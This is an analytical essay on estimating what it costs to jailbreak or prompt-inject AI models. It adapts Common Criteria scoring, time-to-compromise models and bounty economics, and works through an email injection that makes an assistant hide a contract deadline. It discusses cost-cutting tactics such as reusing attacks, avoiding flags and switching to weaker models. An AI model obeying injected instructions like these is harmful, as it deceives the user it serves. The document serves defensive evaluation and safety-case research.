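Measuring an attack in dollars or computing leaves out most of the attacker's skill and labour. People who test ordinary software and hardware have tried to account for these in three ways: scoring the resources an attack needs, timing intruders, and looking at how much money it takes to persuade someone to hand over a flaw.

### Scoring an attack

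The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. When evaluators find a way to break a product, they rate the attack potential, the effort needed to create and carry out the attack. The current manual for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), assigns points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
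| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack impossible) |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

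The total gives the class of attacker who could carry out the attack: Basic (0 to 9 points), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) or Beyond High (25 and over). A product's maker claims that it resists attackers up to one of these classes. If the maker claims High and evaluators find an attack that scores 21 points, the product fails.

The manual's example is an intruder guessing a number that a user has chosen as a password. In the worst case, the number has four different digits and isn't a run such as 3456, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows five guesses every five minutes, so finding the right number takes about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point and places it below Basic. But its tables give the attack at least 2 points, one for taking up to a week and one for easy access, and they class any total from 0 to 9 as Basic.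 A trained evaluator who followed the example would therefore disagree with one who followed the tables, even about a very simple attack.

An AI safeguard test could use the same procedure. Suppose a developer hires an expert to attack its chatbot's filters, and the expert finds a universal jailbreak in nine days, using published research, a short script and 15 accounts, most of which the developer closes during the attack. The nine days score 2, the expertise scores 6, and the published research and script score 0. The manual measures opportunity partly by how many copies of the product an attacker uses up, and 10 to 99 copies count as moderate, which scores 4. If each account counts as a copy, the 15 accounts fall in that range and the total is 12, which is rated Enhanced-Basic.

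That result depends on how the evaluator classifies the script. The manual counts "simple attack scripts" as standard equipment and more extensive ones as specialised, so an evaluator who thought the script was extensive would add 4 points, raising the total to 16, or Moderate. A developer that claimed to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers would fail with 12 points and pass with 16.

The score would also drop sharply if the specialist posted the jailbreak online. A layman could then copy it within a day from a single account, for a total of 1 point, even though the filters hadn't changed. The drop fairly reflects how publication makes an attack easier. A score therefore needs a date, and discovery and copying need separate scores.

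### Which factors fit badly

The elapsed-time scale is too coarse for short attacks. UK AISI's experts took 10 minutes to break one model and over 7 hours to break another, and both times score 0. The scale also doesn't account for the number of people working. A month-long contest with 2,000 entrants gets 4 points for time, the same as one person working for a month. The level for several experts doesn't correct for this, because it applies only when an attack needs different fields of expertise.

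Knowledge of the target will usually score 0, because the levels above "public" cover documents that a developer shares under a confidentiality agreement or keeps within certain teams. Most jailbreakers never see such documents and learn about the filters by trial and error. Equipment is hard to separate from expertise when anyone can rent a language model that writes attacks about as well as an average contest entrant. By the table, that model is standard equipment and its user is a layman. Common Criteria allows for this, since equipment can replace expertise or time, and evaluators are supposed to rate the lowest-scoring combination.

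The "window of opportunity" factor can also apply to jailbreaking. Some hardware attacks destroy the chip, so the attacker needs replacements, much as a jailbreaker has to replace closed accounts. But accounts are easy to buy from resellers, so 15 accounts may deserve fewer points than 15 smart cards.

Adding up points is a crude way to combine the factors. An expert adds 6 points whether the work takes a day or five months, though the expert's wages grow with every hour. One month of an expert's time and three months of a layman's both score 10, but they may not cost the same or give the same chance of success. The manual describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets the authorities that supervise evaluations adjust them for particular technologies. No one seems to have calibrated them for language models.

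The procedure also needs a successful attack to score. If a contest ends without a break, an analyst can score the resources that failed, but can't tell from that what would have succeeded. Describing those resources properly would still help. The European standard EN 17640, listed in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets skill levels for evaluators as well as the work planned for each task. Contest organisers fix the time but rarely describe the participants' skill. They could use the five factors as report headings without assigning points.

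### Timing intruders

*Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded what they did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on this and similar experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. While they are learning, they rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. Next they work through standard attacks and succeed much more often. When these run out, they have to invent new attacks, and they rarely succeed again.

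In the standard phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as they would be if the chance of a breach per hour were constant. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) put the average at about 4 hours for a team of two amateurs. They were unsure whether this meant 4 hours of work in total or 4 for each person, so a breach may have taken 8 hours of labour.

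The hazard was therefore constant only in the middle phase. Over all three phases, it would rise and later fall. This matters for a contest in which most people stay only a few hours, because many of them may leave while still learning. A steady hazard among those who stay would then be weak evidence of how long a newcomer needs, or of what happens when the familiar tricks stop working.

The experiment also timed repeated breaches, so the 4-hour average, like a contest's overall ASR, can understate the effort needed for a first one.

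Observations of real attacks fit a constant hazard less well. In a large 2014 study, Hannes Holm analysed intrusions detected on working computers and found that longer-tailed curves fitted the times better than the exponential did. We would expect this if some computers are much more exposed than others, just as mixed skill makes the pooled hazard fall in a contest. However, the time between intrusions on a computer also depends on how often anyone attacks it, so Holm's results are better evidence about how soon a typical computer will suffer an intrusion than about how many hours an attacker must work.

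### A model that separates copying from invention

McQueen and colleagues estimated how much security upgrades had slowed attackers on a small industrial control system. They had no timed attacks on it, so they based the estimate on three situations. In the first, the attacker already has an exploit (a working attack program) for a known flaw and needs one day to use it. In the second, the attacker has no exploit and tries to find or write one for a known flaw, which takes 5.8 days for each flaw tried. In the third, no known flaw is usable, so the attacker must wait for a new flaw or discover one.

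The chance of having a ready exploit is

P = 1 − e^(−vm/k),

where v is the number of known flaws in the component under attack, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k = 9,447 is the number of flaws in a public database. A novice has 50 exploits and an expert 450. The expected time is

T = P × t₁ + (1 − P) × [(1 − u) × t₂ + u × t₃],

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times in the three situations and u is the chance that the attacker can't use any of the known flaws. An expert can use them all, so u = 0. With 19 known flaws, P is about 60%, and the expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

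The table shows the estimated days to break the weakest component before the upgrades, after them, and in a hypothetical case with no known flaws.

| Known flaws | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (before) | 55.5 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 11 (after) | 79.1 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 0 (imaginary) | 193.4 | 92.0 | 45.9 | 21.0 |

The upgrades removed 86% of the flaws across the whole system, but only 8 of the 19 in the weakest component, so they delayed an expert by less than a day. A developer who blocks most of a long list of public jailbreaks may likewise add little to attacker cost if a few good ones still work.

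These figures are clearly structured guesses. McQueen and colleagues say they did not validate them and chose one day as the time for a ready exploit "somewhat arbitrarily". They relied on one expert to judge which of 20 flaws attackers at each skill level could use. They report novice times of 55.5 and 79.1 days, but the printed formula gives about 34 and 51. A later revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

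The model assumes a constant hazard for new flaws without testing it, partly because Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate for the software he studied. That is weak support, since the data may also have been compatible with a changing rate. For attackers who have to write an exploit, McQueen and colleagues chose a curve on which the hazard starts at zero and rises, which seems sensible for any attack that needs preparation.

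The division between copying, adapting and inventing attacks applies well to jailbreaks. It explains much of the gap between AISI's two times, because only the longer one included inventing an attack. The numbers from ordinary computer security do not apply, so an analyst would have to measure how often public jailbreaks still work on the target, and how long people of different skill levels take to repair or replace the ones that don't.

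### What a reward reveals

Instead of timing attackers, a developer can estimate their cost by offering a reward for reported flaws. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. If somebody reports a flaw for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. If the developer repairs every reported flaw until the reports stop, the reward becomes a lower limit on the cost to break, because anyone who could find another flaw for less should already have reported it.

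Schechter's 2004 thesis called this kind of measure the market price of a vulnerability, according to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). A market price has the advantage of including skill, tools and risk in one number, without anyone having to measure each one separately.

To avoid overpaying, Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. The attacker who can find a flaw most cheaply might want to wait for more money, but waiting too long would let a rival claim the reward, so the final price may be close to the second-cheapest attacker's cost. If one jailbreaker is far better than everybody else, the price could be well above what that person needed to spend.

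A paid reward can also be lower than the cost of finding the flaw. Financial Cryptography discusses a Windows exploit that Russian hackers sold for $4,000 to anyone who could pay. With ten buyers, they could have recovered a discovery cost of $40,000. The $4,000 was a realistic cost for a buyer, but possibly a poor estimate for someone who had to find the flaw themselves.

### When an unclaimed prize means something

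Whether an unclaimed prize says anything about a system depends on who considered trying for it. Let R be the prize, q the chance that a valid break actually gets paid, λ the hunter's hazard rate, and w the value of an hour spent on something else. An hour of searching earns λqR on average, so it is worthwhile only if λqR is more than w. In terms of the mean time to a break, the condition is

1/λ < qR/w.

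An unclaimed prize is compatible with very different attacker costs. For a $25,000 prize, the search is worthwhile to an able person who values an hour at $100 and sees an 80% chance of being paid if they expect a break to take less than 200 hours on average. For someone who values an hour at $300 and sees a 50% chance of payment, the limit is about 42 hours.

Even these limits reflect what people believed about the difficulty, and a capable person may overestimate it and never start. If people did try and fail, the hours they spent are better evidence than the size of the prize, and the organiser should analyse them as censored observations. If nobody capable of winning the prize had heard of it, the lack of a winner is not evidence about the system, however large the prize was.

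People who expect to be paid may still have better offers. Vlcek reports in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that brokers pay up to $9 million for a set of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in portraying discovery as valuable. Still, a researcher who can build such exploits would have little financial reason to spend months on a $25,000 jailbreak prize. Many jailbreakers can't build them, so the smartphone price matters less for them.

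### Jailbreak rewards and software rewards

Entrants in Anthropic's later bounties left one goal unclaimed, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the entrants had missed, which showed that the goal was achievable. The entrants' failure therefore does not establish a minimum for what those experts would need to spend.

Claimed prizes for jailbreaks are also hard to interpret, because entrants seem willing to work for little money. Anthropic paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work in its public demo, or roughly $15 an hour, and its first bounty paid about $20 an hour. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the demo's labour would have cost $370,000. Entrants may accept low pay partly because they misjudge their chances, but curiosity and reputation probably explain much of the gap. A criminal who had to hire all the entrants could not count on paying so little.

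The winners also might not have sold to a criminal for the same price. Someone who would report a jailbreak to the developer for $20,000 may refuse to sell it to a stranger at any price, or demand far more because of the legal risk. Schechter's upper limit holds best for people who care only about the money.

Rewards for ordinary software flaws do not measure how hard it is to jailbreak a model. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex. A critical flaw can earn a base reward of up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. These rewards are for flaws that might, for example, expose other customers' data, not for getting ChatGPT to answer a forbidden question, so comparing the $172,000 with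 a $25,000 jailbreak prize would not show which defence is stronger.

OpenAI's rewards are also an imperfect measure of the cost of finding software flaws. The company pays more for severe flaws, clear reports and loyal researchers, so the amount partly reflects what a report is worth to it. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, but that doesn't mean flaws became four times as hard to find. OpenAI's engineers also use its own models to search for flaws, which may remove those that are cheap to find before outsiders can report them.

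Rewards for software flaws and rewards for jailbreaks overlap when a software flaw lets an attacker bypass the safeguards, as the programming error in Anthropic's first bounty did. An attacker can take the cheaper route, so a high price for jailbreaks is little reassurance if a software error gives the same answers for less.

### Random answers and silent updates

Older security tests assume that a successful attack will work again. Common Criteria requires documentation detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat each test, and the overall result should be identical. A jailbreak that works on one attempt in five would fail most such checks but would still be useful to an attacker who can retry. The basic model in the Common Criteria manual leaves out luck, but evaluators can adjust a rating for it. For AI models, they would need to make this adjustment routinely, by stating how often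 the attack works and counting the accounts an attacker would lose through repeated failures.

A bounty needs to be defined just as precisely. If the developer pays for a single success, a lucky answer is enough to collect the bounty. A jailbreak that works on most of a list of requests is more useful to a criminal, and the price for one will usually be higher.

Updates are a harder problem. Common Criteria evaluators check that the product they test has the same version reference as the one up for certification, but a company can change a hosted model's filters overnight without telling anyone. An attacker-cost estimate for the old filters may then be too high or too low for the new ones. Analysts can't simply add together the hours of failed work on earlier versions, or the months a prize went unclaimed. A reward open for a year might have covered twelve versions, the latest for only a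 month.

Frequent updates can also protect a system. In one of the manual's examples, a secret key changes every week and the attack on it takes two weeks, so the attacker has no window of opportunity. Weekly filter updates would work as well only if each one wiped out the attacker's progress. A new key does this, but after a filter update a jailbreaker keeps what they learned about how the model responds, and some attacks work unchanged even on new models. A developer could measure the benefit of updates by running last month's successful attacks on this month's filters and timing how long the attackers take to repair the ones that fail.

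## How would one contest result be converted for a real attacker?

Suppose an attacker wants to send one email that makes a victim's AI assistant, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, hide a contract deadline without the victim noticing. In the indirect prompt injection contest, entrants made about 12,000 attempts on that model, and 0.5% succeeded. Entrants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Turning those figures into hours and dollars takes several steps, most of which need an assumption.

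### From 12,000 attempts to a starting figure

A success rate of 0.5% means one break per 200 attempts, or about 60 breaks across the contest. Two hundred attempts is a fair estimate for an attacker who would accept any of the contest's harmful actions. An attacker who knew which 13 scenarios could be broken would need fewer. If entrants spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, those 13 received about 4,200 attempts, or 70 per break.

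The email attacker needs one particular action. If attempts were spread evenly, each of the 37 scenarios received about 324 (12,000/37). If nobody broke a scenario, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 108 on its mean attempts per success. That bound is below the average of 200, so the lack of a success doesn't show that the scenario is harder than average. Even at the average success rate, 324 attempts would all fail about 20% of the time (0.995³²⁴).

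If all 37 scenarios were equally hard, chance would leave only about seven unbroken, but the contest left 24. Some of those 24 must therefore be harder than average, but the published results don't show which. Pooling their roughly 7,800 failed attempts into one much higher bound would be wrong, because an analyst would be choosing the scenarios after seeing that nobody had broken them.

The share of unbroken scenarios gives a better starting figure. If every scenario takes m attempts on average to break for the first time, then

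e^(−324/m) = 24/37,

so m = 324/ln(37/24), or about 750 attempts. The 95% interval runs from roughly 450 to 1,300. The estimate is almost four times the 200 attempts per break because only 13 of the 60 or so breaks were the first in their scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues did not publish the hours spent, so the conversion to dollars is a guess. If the attacker writes and tests ten emails an hour and labour costs $100 an hour, 750 attempts take 75 hours and cost $7,500. At five emails an hour they cost $15,000, and at 20 they cost $3,750.

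This calculation assumes that all scenarios are equally hard and got equal attention, that the chance of success stays constant, that the judge was right, and that the attacker is as good as whoever made the average attempt. Equal attention is probably the weakest assumption. If entrants gave up on a hard scenario after 60 attempts, its bound is 20 attempts, not 108. A few very hard scenarios could also push the true mean far above 750.

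### What raises the cost

Unlike the contest entrants, the email attacker would first have to find out which tools the assistant has and how it identifies the message about the deadline. Nobody has measured how much work this adds. It may add little for a widely sold assistant, because the attacker can open an account, fill an inbox with invented messages and practise there. For a company's private system, learning these details could be the largest part of the attacker's work.

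Practice creates another cost, since a vendor can notice the failures. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that counting all attempts equally misses this. They write the cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system marks as bad, c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. They recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can put in their own prices.

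One study tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The study's redesigned version, meant to avoid flags, needed 311, with 79 flagged. Based on Meta's published rules, the study assumed that an account lasts for seven flagged uploads, so the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. Ranking the attacks by total queries would put them in the wrong order for almost any attacker. The redesigned attack makes 86 more queries but triggers 93 fewer flags, so it is cheaper whenever a flag adds at least about as much cost as an ordinary query.

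Avoiding flags doesn't always lower an attacker's total cost. Another redesigned attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if a flag costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

The same calculation works for Opus, but the share of attempts a vendor would flag is unknown because the organisers asked vendors to turn their filters off. The table assumes 750 attempts and seven flags per account. The $20 account price is invented, and the $500 is the deposit FAR.AI's chief executive has suggested.

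| Share of attempts flagged | Accounts used up | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | $220 | $5,500 |
| 50% | 54 | $1,080 | $27,000 |

At $20 an account, bans add little to the $7,500 of labour. If each account also requires a deposit, bans could cost more than three times as much as the labour. Detection may be a bigger problem than money. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of research on evading classifiers, points out that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. If half of the 750 attempts were flagged, that would be 375. Both papers are about classifiers, mostly for images, so their numbers apply only loosely to language models.

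Attacks that fail when repeated also raise the cost. The contest judged each attack only once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the model they had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. If each accepted attack has a 50% chance of working in the victim's inbox, the attacker needs two on average, which at most doubles the search. Testing for reliability adds few attempts compared with the 750 above. If an attack succeeds 29 times in a row, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works at least 90% of the time.

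The effect of patching depends on how long the attacker needs the attack to last. Patching barely affects someone who sends one email on the day the attack is ready, but someone who wants the attack to work all year has to repair it after every patch. If a repair takes ten hours, monthly patches raise the year's labour from 75 hours to 195, and daily patches raise it to 3,725, which is too much for one person.

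A developer can patch an attack only if it learns about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting one. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks bind participants to confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow them to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model's answers, and got only an automated reply. Anyone whose estimate assumes quick patching should therefore explain how the developer would learn of the attack.

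### What lowers the cost

A determined attacker can concentrate on one scenario, which hardly anyone in the contest did. If 150 people, a typical number for one model, shared the 12,000 attempts on Opus evenly, each made 80, or about two per scenario. Even if 50 people made 88% of the attempts, each of them made about six per scenario. The estimate of 750 attempts therefore reflects many people each making a few attempts per scenario. One person making 750 attempts at the same email might learn what nearly works and finish sooner, or might run out of ideas. We can't tell which from the contest data, although past adaptive attacks suggest that persistence often works.

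Existing attacks can shorten the search. Of the organisers' collection of 2,679 successful attacks, 2.5%, or about 67, worked on Opus. At least 22 of those successes came from the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus. Excluding those 44 attacks, the success rate is at most 1.7%, or about one in 60 attempts, compared with one in 200 in the contest.

Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better and worked on Opus at least 12% of the time. An attacker who already had a set of them would need to try about eight. But entrants needed about 100 attempts for each break of Sonnet, so creating eight such attacks would take about 800 attempts, four times as many as breaking Opus once directly. Developing attacks on Sonnet first makes sense only if attempts on it are much cheaper or less closely watched.

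Groups can share skills as well as finished attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques. Members trained this way start with part of the discovery work already done.

A free choice of target can reduce an attacker's effort more than anything else. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke once in about 12 attempts, so an attacker willing to use either Gemini or Opus would need only a seventeenth as many attempts on Gemini. Timm and colleagues, who also found large differences between leading models, warn that people stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. For such a person, the relevant figure is the effort needed to break whichever model is easiest to break among those capable of the task.

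The email attacker cannot choose which assistant to attack, because the victim has already picked it. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people gets part of the benefit of choosing, since some recipients will use weaker assistants.

### Are jailbroken answers worse?

A person shopping for the weakest model also cares whether its answers are any good. If a jailbreak makes a model less accurate, the attacker pays for some useless answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

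tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy)/base accuracy,

counting only questions on which the jailbreak got an answer. If a model is normally right 90% of the time and a jailbroken one 60%, the tax is a third.

It is hard to check whether dangerous instructions are correct, so the researchers used harmless questions with known answers and made models refuse them. In some tests they told or trained the model not to discuss biology or mathematics. In others they reworded school arithmetic to be about bombs, and tested a version about unicorns to check that the rewording itself did no damage. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from close to zero, when the attacker retrained the model or filled the prompt with examples of compliance, up to 92% on mathematics, for attacks such as PAIR in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The tax was similar for Llama 3.1 with 8, 70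 and 405 billion parameters.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion about capability. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and asked multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a careful attacker would. The average loss in capability was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

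The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and a more capable model is better at decoding ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku could not. Capability helps less if an attack garbles the question or distracts the model from it. This may have happened with PAIR, even though Nikolić and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to change the question. The two studies also had no models in common. The 2026 evidence is the better guide to current models, but it covers only one company's models.

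Most of the 28 attacks don't get past the filters, so the average loss of accuracy also matters less than the loss from those that do. Boundary point jailbreaking evaded Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of harmful test requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A cipher based on Fibonacci numbers evaded them 52% to 92% of the time and reduced accuracy by about a third. An attacker who can't run the automated search that boundary point jailbreaking needs may have to accept worse answers.

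If the attacker can recognise a wrong answer and ask again, and each try is independent, the cost per correct answer is the ordinary cost divided by (1 − tax). A tax of 7.7% raises the cost by 8%, a tax of 33.1% raises it by 49%, and a tax of 92% multiplies it by 12.5. The tax reduces success more in long tasks whose errors go unnoticed. If each of ten steps loses 7.7% of its chance of success, the whole task keeps 45% of its original chance of success (0.923¹⁰).

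Zhu and colleagues found some signs of this. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning questions than on recall questions, and in a preliminary test of an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had an average loss of 40%. Timm and colleagues cite the study as showing that the tax disappears as models improve. That claim is too strong for long tasks, though they are right that a defender shouldn't count on the tax.

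The email example needs no separate correction for the tax, because the contest counted a break only if the assistant carried out the harmful action correctly. The 0.5% therefore already reflects any loss of ability.

### From attacker effort to attackers deterred

A developer usually wants to know how many attackers would be stopped if an attack required a given amount of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate this from measured effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. The paper's example covers novices who work alone, have less than $30,000, and need weeks of an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

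Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a real attacker would make. Red team members then try to get answers to them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Real bans would interrupt this work, so the developer instead tells members when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

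During the test, the developer patches after every three answered requests as well as daily. With daily patches alone, a red-team member who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next patch, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day.

The resulting curve gives E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and let p(t) be the chance of success after t days. Then

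p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but reaches each point E(r) days later. The expected harm per year is

attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Subtracting the harm expected with no assistant at all gives the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unguarded assistant's curve, which seems to be a slip.)

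Suppose an attacker's project needs 90 requests at three a day. It would take 30 days with an unguarded assistant, and the developer estimates from red-team results that safeguards add 60 days. If the share of attackers willing to work for t days is e^(−t/60), 61% would finish without the safeguards and 22% with them, so the safeguards deter almost two-thirds of those who would have finished. If the red team was slower than real attackers, and evasion adds only 20 days, 43% would finish, about twice as many as the developer expected.

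The assumption about how long attackers are willing to work matters even more. The same 60-day delay stops every attacker if they would all give up after 80 days, but none if they would all work for 100. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate the distribution of how long attackers would work, so the result combines a careful red-team measurement with a guess. They call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters but argue that it is generally better than no model.

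They also list six assumptions and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them cautious:

- **Attackers need at least two weeks.** This excludes fast attacks. One email that hides a deadline does its damage at once, so the method fits the Opus example badly.
- **The number of attempts per year is fixed.** A helpful assistant might tempt more people to try, and strong safeguards might put some off before they start.
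- **Attempts are independent.** One published jailbreak helps everybody at the same moment.
- **The assistant affects risk only through time.** Money, fear of arrest and wrong answers then have to be converted into hours.
- **Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.** In practice they may skip the blocked requests or take them to a weaker model.
- **Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day.** The developer can be cautious by choosing a high number.

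The formulas also use the same p(t) for everyone, so they leave out any link between persistence and skill. If the people willing to work longest are also the best at evading safeguards, the formulas understate the risk.

One developer's safeguards may add 60 days to an attacker's work on its own assistant yet deter nobody overall, because the attacker can switch to a weaker model from another developer. The first developer could still truthfully claim in its safety case that its own product adds little risk. A government that wants to estimate the total risk would have to use the capable model that takes attackers the least effort.

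For published jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer responding quickly. After release, the red team keeps working and searches the internet and black markets as an attacker would, and the developer corrects any dangerous change within a month. In their simulation, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears. Both periods are illustrative, and a developer would need to work out its own.

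The red team also has to be at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and give them no shares in the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. It adds that relating the measured difficulty to overall risk still needs research. An ordinary contest meets few of these conditions, and its published totals don't include the individual curves the method needs.

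### A template for reporting

A usable estimate specifies the attacker, the goal and the budget, gives a range, and lists what nobody tested. For the email attacker, the range can come from three cases.

In the cheap case, a scenario takes 450 attempts, but the attacker's collection of existing attacks cuts that to 150. At 20 attempts an hour, the cost is about $750. In the middle case, 750 attempts double to 1,500 because attacks fail when repeated, and the attacker makes 10 an hour. Labour costs $15,000, and if the vendor flags half the attempts, replacing accounts at $20 each adds about $2,000. In the expensive case, 1,300 attempts double to 2,600, the attacker makes five an hour, and the total cost is about $56,000.

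| Item | Entry for the email attacker |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person about as skilled as whoever made the average contest attempt, paid $100 an hour, with a practice account |
| Goal | One given harmful action by an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5 as tested in the contest, without the victim noticing |
| Budget | 100 hours of work; the chance of success is about 17% in the expensive case, 49% in the middle case and almost 100% in the cheap case |
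| Range | $750 to $56,000 on average, with a middle estimate of $17,000 |
| Not tested | The vendor's filters, learning about the victim's system, sustained work on one scenario, automated attacks, and patches made since the contest |

Most of the width of the 75-fold range comes from guesses about speed, reuse and reliability, so the range is not a confidence interval. The organiser could replace the guess about speed by logging each entrant's hours, and the guess about reliability by rerunning each successful attack 20 or 30 times. Both would cost little compared with the contest's $40,000 in prizes.
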